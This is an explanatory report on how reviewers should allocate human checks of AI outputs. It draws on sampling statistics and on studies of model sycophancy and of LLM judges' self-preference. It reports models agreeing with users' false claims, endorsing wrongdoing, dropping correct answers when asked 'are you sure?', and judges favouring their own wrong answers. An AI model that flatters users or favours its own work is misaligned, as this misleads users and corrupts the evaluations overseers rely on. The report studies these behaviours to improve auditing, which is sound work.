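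In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found much the same with real model answers. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions by the model's stated confidence, then simulated 5,000 audits at each of several sample sizes. With 200 checks, the typical error was 2.46 points under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation, even though they gave the Neyman version the true error rates. Giving every group the same number of checks was much worse, at 4.56 points, because it used many of them on groups containing few answers.

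*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) points out that unequal rates save more when the more reliable class is also the larger one. This is the case at a base rate of 90%, where agreements are both common and mostly right. But unequal rates can also make the estimate worse. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on existing human ratings. This happened when an automatic judge gave confident scores to outputs that people disagreed about, because methods that relied on its confidence checked too few of those outputs. They recommend starting with proportional sampling.

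A reviewer deciding whether to check directionally needs to estimate the difference between the two classes' error rates. In the 50% example, the best split for this is about 125 agreements and 75 disagreements. The smaller class gets more checks than under Neyman allocation because both error rates count equally in the difference.

Human labels can also be used to calibrate a judge, a second model that then marks all the outputs. This is Lee and colleagues' correction, described in the first section. Choi and colleagues compared it with direct checking for 56 pairs of models on the same set of questions. Calibrating the judge required fewer human labels for only six pairs, even though their calculation left out the extra labels needed to find enough right and wrong answers for the calibration.

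### What a one-sided sample hides

If the reviewer uses all 200 checks on agreements, they learn nothing about disagreements. At a base rate of 50%, they would find errors in 34% of the outputs they checked, when the overall error rate is 27.5%. At a base rate of 90%, they would find errors in 5.5%, when the overall rate is 9.5%, and they wouldn't know that almost half the disagreements were wrong.

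Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose screening test was positive. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates the bias with a hypothetical cancer scan of 500 patients. The scan is abnormal in 100 patients, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five.

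Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But doctors biopsied three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal scans. If the same proportions hold for the patients who weren't biopsied, there are about 67 cancers in the abnormal group and 50 in the normal group, so the scan detects 57% of cancers. This mistake, called verification bias, is common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found it in 54% of them.

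Directional checking can make a model look more biased than it is for the same reason. If half the claims are true and the reviewer checks 173 agreements and 27 disagreements, they will find about 60 false claims that the model agreed with and 25 that it disputed. They could conclude from these counts that the model agrees with 71% of false claims, when it really agrees with 50%. A reviewer who then moved more checks to agreements would get a higher figure still, and might take it as proof that the policy was right.

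The repair is to estimate each class's error rate separately and weight it by the size of the class:

overall error rate = (share of outputs that are agreements × their error rate) + (share that are disagreements × their error rate).

In the example, this gives 0.725 × 34.5% + 0.275 × 9.1% = 27.5%, which is correct. The same weighting brings the estimate of how often the model agrees with false claims back to 50%.

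This works only if the reviewer chooses at random within each class. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the error rates within each class stay unbiased if the decision to check depends only on the test result, but not if it also depends on other information about the patient. A reviewer who picks the agreements that look most suspicious will probably catch more errors, but will overestimate how many agreements are wrong. The reviewer should leave those checks out of the estimate.

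If one class of outputs gets no checks, weighting the other checks can't make up for it. Choi and colleagues calculate the range of possible error rates when the unchecked outputs could all be right or all be wrong. If the reviewer checks 200 agreements and finds 69 errors, the overall error rate could be from 6.9% to 86.9%. If the reviewer chose those agreements at random, they can estimate that about 34% of all agreements are wrong, which narrows the range to between 25% and 52.5%. To narrow it further, the reviewer has to check some disagreements.

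### The case for a random floor

A random floor guarantees those checks by setting a minimum check rate for every class, with the outputs chosen at random. With a floor of 10%, the reviewer would check about 27 of the 275 disagreements and use the other 173 checks on agreements.

The 27 checks will turn up two or three errors if 9% of disagreements are wrong, and about 13 if the error rate rises to 47%. A reviewer who investigates whenever they find seven or more errors would raise a false alarm less than 1% of the time, and would miss a rise to 47% less than 1% of the time.

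A floor this small is much worse at detecting modest changes. If the error rate doubled from 9% to 18%, the reviewer would find seven or more errors only about one time in five. Cronin and Vickers show how unstable estimates based on a handful of errors can be. In their cancer example, the corrected share of cancers the scan detects is 57% if the 40 biopsies in the normal group find five cancers, 77% if they find two, 87% if one, and 100% if none. One clean batch of 27 is therefore not enough to show that disagreements are safe to ignore.

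At a base rate of 50%, the floor reduces the number of errors caught from 69 to 62. If the base rate has risen to 90% without the reviewer knowing, the same 173 and 27 checks catch 22 errors, compared with 11 from checking only agreements. The reviewer also learns that the rule is pointing the wrong way, and by checking disagreements first they could catch 51 in the next batch. Losing seven errors per batch seems a reasonable price unless the reviewer has good reason to think the base rate is stable. (A floor also helps if the model or its maker adapts to the checking rule, which a later section discusses.)

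A percentage alone isn't quite enough, though. When 90% of the claims are true, there are only 95 disagreements, so a 10% floor would mean nine or ten checks and four or five errors, which the reviewer could easily put down to chance. It is safer to set a minimum number of checks as well. The procedure for allocating human labels in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) is similar to Neyman allocation but requires a minimum number in every class.

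### Setting a check rate for each output

So far the reviewer has sorted outputs only by direction, but might also know the subject, the user's expertise or the model's confidence. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, developed a way to give each output its own check rate and still get an unbiased estimate of an average, such as the share of users who are right.

The method starts with the model's answer for every item. When a check finds an error, the reviewer adds a correction divided by the probability of checking that item. An error in an output with a 10% chance of being checked therefore counts ten times, to account for similar errors in outputs the reviewer didn't check.

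Zrnic and Candès show that the best check rate is proportional to the square root of the model's average squared error. When outputs are either right or wrong, this is the square root of the error rate. With error rates of 34% for agreements and 9% for disagreements, the reviewer should check agreements at about twice the rate of disagreements, which means 167 checks of agreements and 33 of disagreements. This is close to the Neyman split and much less lopsided than the 200 and 0 that would catch the most errors.

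When Zrnic and Candès train a model to predict these errors, it predicts only their size, not their direction. Direction affects how often an output is checked only if it helps predict how large the error is. If a flattering model is equally likely to be wrong when it praises and when it criticizes, their rule checks both at the same rate, however well known the flattery is.

The method is vulnerable to misplaced confidence. If an output with a 1% chance of being checked is checked and found to be wrong, that error counts a hundred times and can distort the whole estimate. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix their rule with uniform checking. In the version that updates as results come in, they give each rule half the weight. For a reviewer with 200 checks and 1,000 outputs, this guarantees every output at least a 10% chance of being checked, the same floor as in the example above.

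In experiments on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, the method's largest savings in labels were 80% or more, compared with standard sampling without a model's predictions. However, the later paper *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can make the estimates very noisy. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, call the original framework brittle and propose learning the checking rule from data. Liu and colleagues adapted the 2025 method to 19 question-answering systems. Their adaptation beat the uniform version of the same procedure for 18 systems, but beat simple proportional sampling for only four.

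### Deciding after seeing the AI's report

These methods are designed to get the best estimate from a fixed number of checks. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents SCALE, a method that instead aims to reach a conclusion of a required reliability at the lowest cost. SCALE chooses between two possible values of a rate, for example whether 10% or 20% of a model's responses break a safety policy.

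SCALE keeps a running score of how strongly the evidence favours one value over the other. For each response, it either gets a human label immediately or consults an AI judge first and then decides whether to get a human label too. Every result changes the score, and the test stops when the score crosses a threshold in either direction. If the responses run out first, SCALE uses a final test with a fixed sample size to decide.

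Whether a human label is worth buying depends on what the AI judge reported. In the researchers' simulations, the judge is right 80% of the time, both for responses that break the policy and for those that don't. When the judge reports no violation, the chance that a human finds one is about 3% if the true violation rate is 10% and 6% if it is 20%, so a human label does little to show which rate is correct. When the judge reports a violation, the chance that a human confirms it is 31% at the lower rate and 50% at the higher one. By SCALE's measure, a human label is then roughly six times as informative. SCALE therefore sends the most informative kind of report to humans first, and moves on to the next kind only if its plan calls for more human labels.

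This judge makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate, so it has no bias that would justify checking one kind of report more than the other. Its reports of violations still need much more checking, because violations are rare and most reports of one are false alarms. A reviewer who finds that one class of output needs more checking shouldn't assume that the model's bias is the reason.

In the simulations, collecting a response and asking the AI judge each cost one unit. When a human label cost 10, SCALE reached its conclusion for 1,093 units on average, compared with 1,718 using only humans and 2,021 using only the AI. This 36% saving over the cheaper alternative was the largest across the human-label costs tested. At a cost of 2, SCALE did no better than using only humans, and at 50 it did no better than using only the AI. With human labels at 10, tightening the permitted error rates from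 5% to 0.01% raised the saving from 35% to 39%. SCALE was compared with using a single source throughout, so these figures don't show how much it would save over sending a random sample of AI reports to humans.

The simulations also assumed that the judge's error rates were known. When they aren't, Ham and colleagues collect a pilot sample in which both the AI judge and a human label every response. They draw responses at random until they have enough of each true kind, estimate the judge's error rates, and make the stopping thresholds stricter to allow for mistakes in the estimates. If the estimates are too rough to plan with, a human labels everything.

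Ham and colleagues prove that the resources used by the pilot become negligible as the permitted error rates approach zero, but they could be large in an ordinary test. If 10% of responses break the policy, finding 50 that do requires checking about 500. At 12 units each, those checks use 6,000 units, nearly ten times what SCALE saved in the simulation above. A pilot of that size would save as much as it used only if the reviewer could apply its results to about ten such tests and the judge's error rates stayed the same throughout.

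## How far can a model's agreement with its user be trusted?

The calculations so far used invented values of *a* and *b*, the chances that a model agrees with a true claim and with a false one. Researchers have measured *b* many times, because agreeing with false claims is the obvious sign of sycophancy. Measurements of *a* are much less common, and without them a reviewer can't tell whether agreement or disagreement is more likely to be wrong.

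### Where the agreement comes from

Ratings that favour agreement can teach a model to agree, as the first section explained. Developers can't ask people to rate every answer a model gives in training, so many use scores from a reward model, a second program trained to predict which answers people would prefer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of Anthropic's preference data, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose.

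Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured how strongly five reward models favour agreement with the user. They took questions that each reward model got right on its own, added a suggested answer from the user, and recorded how often the reward model preferred that suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the rate ranged from 24% to 63%. For one of the newer reward models it was 58%, so on most of those questions a model in training would score higher by repeating the user's mistake than by correcting it. They didn't train any models on these scores, so they can't say how much of the bias a model would learn.

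Some developers use AI judges as raters, and these may favour flattery more than people do. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and two versions of an answer to each, one more flattering than the other. People preferred the flattering version about half the time, while three AI judges preferred it about 75% to 85% of the time. Four reward models chose it about as often as people did, but often on different questions.

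Yang and colleagues trace most sycophancy to earlier stages of training, based on three small models whose developers published a copy after each stage. They gave each copy three tests of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest late increase, 11.7 points on a test of opinions, came from a final stage that rewards answers a program can verify.

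The raters may still be partly responsible. The answers they preferred were more sycophantic on average than those they rejected, by a measure based on the models' internal activity. Many of the example answers in the earlier stage also came from larger models that had been through preference training. But the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many of these examples as preference comparisons. Correcting the ratings could therefore leave much of the bias in place, so a reviewer shouldn't stop checking agreement just because a company has announced such a fix.

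### How often models side with the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people on three sets of messages. The first set was 3,027 requests for advice. Human advisers endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. The second was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The third was 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

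The paper's main finding is that models affirmed users "49% more often" than people did. That figure is almost certainly a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase. The Reddit readers sided with none of the posters, so a relative increase can't be calculated for that set, and the average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49. On this reading, the models endorsed about 87% of users' actions in the advice set. That rate counts only answers that took a clear position, which the typical model did on 885 of the 3,027 requests. The tests are also more than a year old. They were run between March and August 2025, according to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

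The researchers also ran three experiments that suggest how much harm wrong agreement can do. In two, 1,605 people imagined being the person Reddit readers had judged to be wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Those the model supported rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than those it criticized, and were 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

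None of the experiments had a neutral condition. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, so the difference between the groups combines the effects of flattery and criticism. Participants also rated the supportive replies as better, so training on such ratings could reinforce flattery.

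### Measuring both errors

Readers had judged every Reddit poster in that study to be in the wrong, so a model that condemned everyone would have scored perfectly. *PARROT* (2025) also tests only one side. It asks models 1,302 multiple-choice questions with and without a confident false claim from the user, which measures *b* but not *a*.

An earlier study, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), used 2,000 posters whom readers had judged to be in the wrong and 2,000 whom they had judged not to be. If siding with the poster counts as agreement, the study gives both rates. GPT-4o, one of eight models that had to reply with only a verdict, sided with 95% of the posters judged not to be in the wrong and 52% of those judged to be in the wrong. By coincidence, these are almost exactly the figures for the illustrative model in the earlier sections.

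With *p* = 0.5, the formulas give

share of agreements that are wrong = 0.5 × 0.52 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.52) ≈ 35%

share of disagreements that are wrong = 0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.48) ≈ 9%.

GPT-4o's agreement was nearly four times as likely to be wrong as its disagreement. Other models, and even the same model answering in a different format, give different results:

| Model and format | Sides with posters in the right (*a*) | Sides with posters in the wrong (*b*) | Wrong agreements at *p* = 0.5 | Wrong disagreements at *p* = 0.5 | Agreement is riskier if *p* is below |
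|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 95% | 52% | 35% | 9% | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o, free-form advice | 79% | 36% | 31% | 25% | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, verdict only | 85% | 45% | 35% | 21% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, verdict only | 53% | 18% | 25% | 36% | 0.43 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash blamed almost half of the posters who had done nothing wrong. A reviewer who assumed that it flattered users like the other models would have checked its verdicts in favor of posters instead of its verdicts against them. GPT-4o's rates of wrongly blaming and wrongly clearing posters were much closer together when it wrote free-form advice, partly because the researchers counted any mention of wrongdoing by the poster as a verdict against the poster.

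The even split between right and wrong posters is artificial, since the forum's readers find most posters not at fault. If 75% of posters were in the right, 15% of GPT-4o's agreements and 24% of its disagreements would be wrong, so the reviewer should check disagreements more. These figures also depend on readers' verdicts being correct, and readers can be wrong about a stranger's dispute. The models are also old, so a reviewer shouldn't apply these rates to current models.

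The common practice of testing only false claims is a bigger problem than it looks. An earlier section showed how far the crossover moves when *a* changes. Changes in *b* can matter much less. If *a* is 95%, the crossover stays between 0.68 and 0.70 for any value of *b* from 30% to 70%. So for a model like GPT-4o, most benchmarks measure the rate that has little effect on which class is riskier (*b*) and omit the one that has a large effect (*a*).

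### When the user's opinion is evidence

Some agreement is reasonable. If a pharmacist says that two drugs are safe together, a model that was unsure should become more confident that they are. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates this from sycophancy by asking a model for the same probability with nobody's opinion, with a third party's opinion, and with the user's. Suppose the answers are 60%, 70% and 85%. The rise from 60% to 70% could be a response to evidence, but the further 15 points appear only because the opinion is the user's, and *BASIL* counts those as sycophancy.

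They also check whether the model's probabilities are consistent with Bayes' rule. In tests on forecasting conversations and on moral and cultural judgments, they found sycophantic shifts in several models. The shifts generally increased the error in models that already overreacted to new information. In models that underreacted, a push towards the user's view could bring the answer closer to the rational one, though for a bad reason. The method doesn't use correct answers, so it works on questions that have none but can't supply *a* or *b*.

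Even reasonable deference can make a model's agreement less useful than its accuracy suggests. Suppose a model knows nothing about a subject and always agrees with specialists, who are right 90% of the time. Its agreements are also right 90% of the time, but it is just as likely to agree when a specialist is wrong (a likelihood ratio of 1), so a specialist learns nothing from its agreement.

### How the bias varies

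A model that flatters users on one kind of question may not do so on another. Cheng, Yu and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic of their eight models on personal advice and that GPT-4o was among the most. An earlier study of factual questions had ranked Gemini as the more sycophantic of the two. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the finished models sided with the user's opinion on philosophy, politics and language research 92% to 94% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. When users challenged the models' correct answers to mathematical and medical questions, the models gave in 43% to 68% of the time.

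Models' agreement with users also varies within a topic. On the Reddit posts, models were more likely to excuse a poster who was in the wrong if the post mentioned a husband, boyfriend or mother, and less likely if it mentioned a wife or girlfriend. Cheng, Yu and colleagues found that the models exaggerated a pattern already present in the readers' verdicts.

Sycophancy can also increase during a conversation. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three models on questions they answered correctly regardless of the order of the options. All three switched to a wrong answer more often when the user repeated a wrong opinion over several rounds than when the user stated it once. A reviewer of long conversations should therefore sample late answers separately from early ones.

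Sycophancy may also depend on how people access the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the same models' answers through chat interfaces and through programming interfaces, which most researchers use for testing. If the two differ, a sycophancy rate measured through one may not apply to people using the other.

### Overcorrection

Making a model less agreeable can make it reject more true claims. Cheng, Yu and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt asking for direct advice, even if critical. This was the most effective of the six remedies they tested, and it improved the balance of errors for six of the eight models. Across those six models, the share of wrongdoers excused fell from 48% to 26%, but the share of blameless posters condemned rose from about 23% to 46%.

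At a base rate of 50%, the instruction reverses which class needs more checking. Before it, about 38% of the six models' agreements and 30% of their disagreements were wrong. Afterwards, 32% of agreements and 38% of disagreements were wrong. The effect was most extreme for Llama 4 Scout, which then condemned 77% of the posters who were in the right. GPT-4o changed much less, and its agreements were still more likely to be wrong than its disagreements.

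Attempts to remove sycophancy from inside a model have run into the same difficulty. Fein and colleagues removed a pattern in the reward models' internal activity that corresponded to agreeing with the user. They couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) cites a similar finding that using an internal pattern to reduce sycophancy also reduces agreement with users who are correct.

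Training can also overcorrect, though the clearest evidence concerns a different bias. Older reward models tended to favour long answers, so developers trained newer ones on data chosen to remove that preference. Fein and colleagues found that several of the newer models now penalize length, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Training against flattery could plausibly go too far in the same way, so a reviewer should measure both error rates again after any update meant to reduce flattery.

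### Asking "are you sure?"

A user who doubts an answer can easily ask the model to reconsider. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) tested whether this helps. Six models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, and were then asked "Are you sure?" and told to reconsider. They changed 4% to 11% of their answers, and every model's accuracy fell, by 1 to 2.5 percentage points.

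The results for OpenAI's o3 show why the question is a poor check. The model first judged 147 reviews correctly and 53 incorrectly. It then changed 17 answers, abandoning 11 right ones and correcting six wrong ones, which left it with five fewer correct answers. Of the 183 answers it kept, 47 (25.7%) were wrong, compared with 26.5% of all its answers before it was asked, so a user learned almost nothing from hearing the model confirm its answer.

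Jittham's explanation is that models treat the question as a sign of error, because in training a request to reconsider usually followed a poor answer. That fits the results, but the study didn't examine the models' internal workings. It also tested only models that are no longer current, on a single task at which people do little better than chance.

Letting the model reason before it answers may help. *Room to Reconsider* reports that a challenge containing no information can then prompt useful self-correction, whereas Jittham's models had been told to reply with one word. But when Jittham had them list three reasons for their judgment and three against before deciding, they still finished 2 to 5 points below their original accuracy. Even where reconsidering helps on average, the user has to check the facts to know whether the model has corrected a mistake or abandoned a right answer.

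A better quick test is to ask again in a new conversation without giving an opinion, or to describe a dispute from the other person's side. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a test of 11 models that supported whichever side the user took in 48% of moral conflicts. If the answer depends on who is asking, the agreement is worth checking properly. This quick test can't detect an ordinary factual mistake, though, because the model will probably repeat it whoever asks.

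### The dispute over what counts

Researchers don't agree on what sycophancy is. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five main ways of measuring it and points out that none of this research tests whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Ye and colleagues call it a "fragmented construct" in the title of their expert survey, which is cited in *Sycophantic Praise* (2026).

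Researchers disagree about whether a sycophantic answer has to be wrong. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes calling an answer sycophantic if the model affirms the user at the expense of independent judgment or appropriate correction, even if what it says is true. Atwell and colleagues' measure can likewise count a shift as sycophantic when it brings the model closer to the truth. Tests that count how often a model abandons a correct answer would miss both cases.

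The choice of definition determines what a reviewer has to look for. Comparing an answer with the facts will catch false agreement, but it will miss cases where the answer is true and the model would have agreed whatever the facts were. To catch those, the reviewer has to ask the question again with a different opinion attached.

The definition of sycophancy also affects how the reviewer sorts the outputs. If a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, the reply contradicts the user's words. Cheng, Lee and colleagues still count it as sycophantic, because it protects the user's self-image. A program that sorted replies by literal agreement would class it as going against the model's bias, so a directional rule would check it less.

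### Which answers to check

The measured rates support the earlier calculation. Agreement needs more checking when users are often wrong and the model rarely disputes true claims, while disagreement needs more checking when users are usually right. The rates also show that disagreement may need more checking when someone has instructed the model to be critical.

A reviewer can find out which case applies by testing the model on claims they already know to be true or false, which requires no new checking. If they state 100 true and 100 false claims as a user would, a model that behaves as GPT-4o did on the Reddit posts will dispute about five of the true ones. With so few disputes, the crossover could be anywhere from about 0.61 to 0.80. Using 300 true claims narrows this to roughly 0.65 to 0.75, while adding more false claims barely helps. The test claims should resemble what users ask, since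 the bias varies so much by topic.

The reviewer then needs to estimate how often users are right from the model's agreement rate, as described earlier. If the estimate is well below the range, they should check agreements more than disagreements, and if it is well above, they should check disagreements more. If it is inside the range, agreements and disagreements have fairly similar error rates, so the reviewer loses little by checking both at the same rate.

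## Should a model's verdict in favour of its own work be checked more?

Developers sometimes have a model judge its own answer against another one. The earlier formulas apply here as well. Now *p* is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better, *a* is the chance that it picks its own answer when that answer is better, and *b* is the chance that it picks its own answer when the other one is better. (A model can also assess its work without comparing it to anything, for example by estimating whether its own code works, which the next section covers.)

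### Deserved and undeserved preference

The best-known early study is *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). Models compared summaries of news articles, and those that were better at recognizing their own summaries also favoured them more. But a model that writes the best summaries should prefer them. Chen and colleagues point out that summarizing has no objectively right answer, so it is hard to tell how much of a model's preference was justified.

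Chen and colleagues therefore used mathematics problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and short programming tasks, where they could determine which answers were correct. Eleven judges each compared their own answers with those of the same seven models, without being told who wrote what. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order swapped, and the researchers recorded a tie if it picked a different answer each time. To measure undeserved preference, they looked only at pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was correct.

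Models that did better at a task were generally better judges of it. But when the strongest models got a question wrong, they tended to stick to their answer. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer over a correct one 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on the knowledge questions.

In the mathematics pairs where exactly one answer was correct, 96.6% of the model's verdicts in its own favour were still right. The model was rarely the one that had made the mistake, so it had few chances to prefer a wrong answer of its own. A reviewer who checked 100 of those verdicts at random would find three or four errors.

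### Someone else's wrong answer

Suppose a judge model answers that Belgium declared independence in 1831, then prefers its answer to another model's correct one, 1830. It may favour its answer because it wrote it, or only because it has the date wrong, in which case it could have made the same mistake about anyone's answer. An evaluator can test this by replacing the judge's answer with a wrong one from a third model and asking the judge to compare that with the correct one. If the judge picks the third model's wrong answer just as readily, authorship doesn't explain the mistake.

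Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added this control to four earlier studies, including the 2024 study of summaries and the one by Chen and colleagues. For each question on which the judge's answer was worse than a competitor's, they found other models whose answers had also lost to that competitor. They then compared the probability that the judge gave to its own losing answer with the probability it gave to the others' losing answers. Here are some of the results for the multiple-choice knowledge questions:

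| Judge | Probability given to its own wrong answer | Probability given to another model's wrong answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 42% | +23 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62% | 43% | +19 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 60% | 47% | +13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 35% | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19% | 31% | −13 |

Llama 3.1 8B seems to show a good deal of undeserved self-preference until the control is applied, when it proves just as bad at rejecting others' wrong answers as its own. Only the difference in the last column can be attributed to authorship.

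The paper's abstract and introduction explain its headline figure of 89.6% differently. In the abstract, the figure refers to the results that remained statistically significant. In the introduction, it is the average share of measured self-preference that the judge's uncertainty accounts for, and the full results support this explanation. For each judge and task, the researchers calculated how far the measured preference fell when they subtracted the control. The average fall is 89.6% over 50 combinations of judge and task, or 93.5% if the four combinations from the summary study are included.

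In the same 50 combinations, judges gave their own losing answers an average probability of 39%, compared with 34% for other models' losing answers. The five-point gap is small, but the 89.6% fall understates it. A judge that flipped a coin would pick its own and other models' losing answers equally often, so its fall would be 100%. The 89.6% fall shows instead that the earlier measure mostly captured bad judging.

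Some self-preference remained after the control. It was statistically significant in 28 of the 54 combinations, and the largest models often had the largest gaps. In the summary study, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 instead favoured other models' inferior summaries, giving them a probability 18 to 23 points higher than they gave their own inferior summaries. GPT-5 labelled which summaries were inferior, so this result depends on those labels being right.

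The control isn't perfect, because two wrong answers can be wrong to different degrees. When the researchers used only answers that made the same mistake as the judge, the results were broadly similar but less precise. They tested only older models, mostly from 2024, and some of the samples were small. The 20-point gap for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics is based on 20 questions that the model got wrong.

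### Checking the hard questions

If a judge backs its own wrong answers 60% of the time, those verdicts need checking whether the cause is bias towards its own work or a failure to recognise the errors. The cause also affects where else a reviewer should look. If difficulty causes most of the wrong verdicts, those on hard questions need more checking even when the judge wrote neither answer.

This is the reasoning behind Chen and colleagues' proposal, mentioned in the first section, to concentrate human review on difficult cases and on tasks the judge does badly. Their proposal is the closest published statement of directional checking, but they raise it only when discussing their results and don't test it.

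A calculation shows why difficulty matters so much. Suppose a judge picks its own answer 86% of the time when that answer is wrong, as Qwen2.5-72B does in mathematics, and assume it does so 97% of the time when that answer is right. It makes 1,000 comparisons, each with exactly one right answer. Its own answer is right 96% of the time on 800 easy questions and 30% of the time on 200 hard ones.

| Questions | Verdicts for its own answer | Of which wrong | Verdicts for the other answer | Of which wrong |
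|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 easy | 773 | 28 (4%) | 27 | 23 (85%) |
| 200 hard | 178 | 120 (67%) | 22 | 2 (9%) |

With 200 checks, a reviewer who picked verdicts at random would catch about 35 of the 173 errors. Checking only verdicts in the judge's own favour would catch fewer, about 31, because most of those verdicts are correct ones on easy questions. Checking all the hard questions would catch 122. The reviewer would catch the most errors, nearly 140, by checking the judge's verdicts in its own favour on hard questions and then its verdicts against itself on easy ones.

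Although this judge strongly favours itself, on easy questions its verdicts against itself are more likely to be wrong than its verdicts for itself. Its own answer to an easy question is nearly always right, so when it picks the other answer it has usually rejected a correct one. Its verdicts for itself are more likely to be wrong only when its own answer is the right one in less than about 67% of comparisons.

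These figures depend on the judge having the same habits on easy and hard questions, which is probably not exactly true. The reviewer also has to know which questions are hard without working through them all. One quick check is to ask the judge the same question several times and see whether its answer changes. Another is to look at its past record on that type of task, in line with Chen and colleagues' recommendation to test how well a model does a task before using it to judge that task.

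Having the judge reason before its verdict may help, but the evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning reduced undeserved self-preference, most of all in models trained to reason at length. Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results when they asked ordinary models to reason step by step. On the knowledge questions, the gap for Llama 3.3 70B was 10 points with reasoning and 23 without. But the probability the model gave to its own wrong answers was 68%, no lower than without reasoning, so a reviewer would have had just as many wrong verdicts to find.

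### Do newer models favour their own work?

The clearest recent evidence comes from medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. They compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave that answer. This way, a model isn't counted as biased just because it writes good answers and ranks them highly.

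All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places. It ranked its own answers between first and second on average, while the others put them between fourth and fifth. Claude Opus 5 had a bias of only 0.97 places, but the other judges already placed its answers second on average, so its bias could not have been much larger.

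The study also shows why a reviewer can't measure this bias by counting how often a model picks itself. One of the two Qwen models ranked its own answers above only 30% of its competitors' answers, but its answers were among the weakest, and the other judges ranked them 0.73 places lower than it did. Opus ranked its own answers above 99% of its competitors' answers, and the other judges mostly agreed.

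Hiding the authors' names made little difference to the bias. On a sample of 200 questions, it averaged 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. The judges seem to respond to something in the text itself, such as its style or the kind of evidence it uses.

The study can't show which verdicts were wrong, because the doctors' own review of the answers wasn't finished and the verdicts could only be compared with other models' judgments. Two judges that each rank their own answer above the other's can't both be right, but a reviewer can't tell from this which one to correct. The study also lacked the control with equally wrong answers. If a model treats a certain dose as correct, it will write that dose in its answer and then approve it in the ranking, but it might also approve the same dose in anyone else's answer.

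Other evidence suggests that some models favour their own answers while others favour them less than other models' answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two outside judges had scored as about equally good. They measured how often a model picked its own answer regardless of the order in which the pair was shown, then subtracted how often it consistently picked a given answer when other models had written both. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer 74% of the time, compared with 43% for other models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own 19% of the time, compared with 42%.

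Eight of the models favoured their own work, nine favoured others' work, and three showed no clear preference. The average across all 20 is about two percentage points in favour of their own work, so knowing only that "models prefer themselves" would barely help a reviewer. The medical study used newer models and a different test. In that study, Claude Sonnet 5, the successor to the model that most strongly disfavoured its own work, favoured its own answers by 0.65 places. A reviewer should therefore measure the preference again when the model or the task changes.

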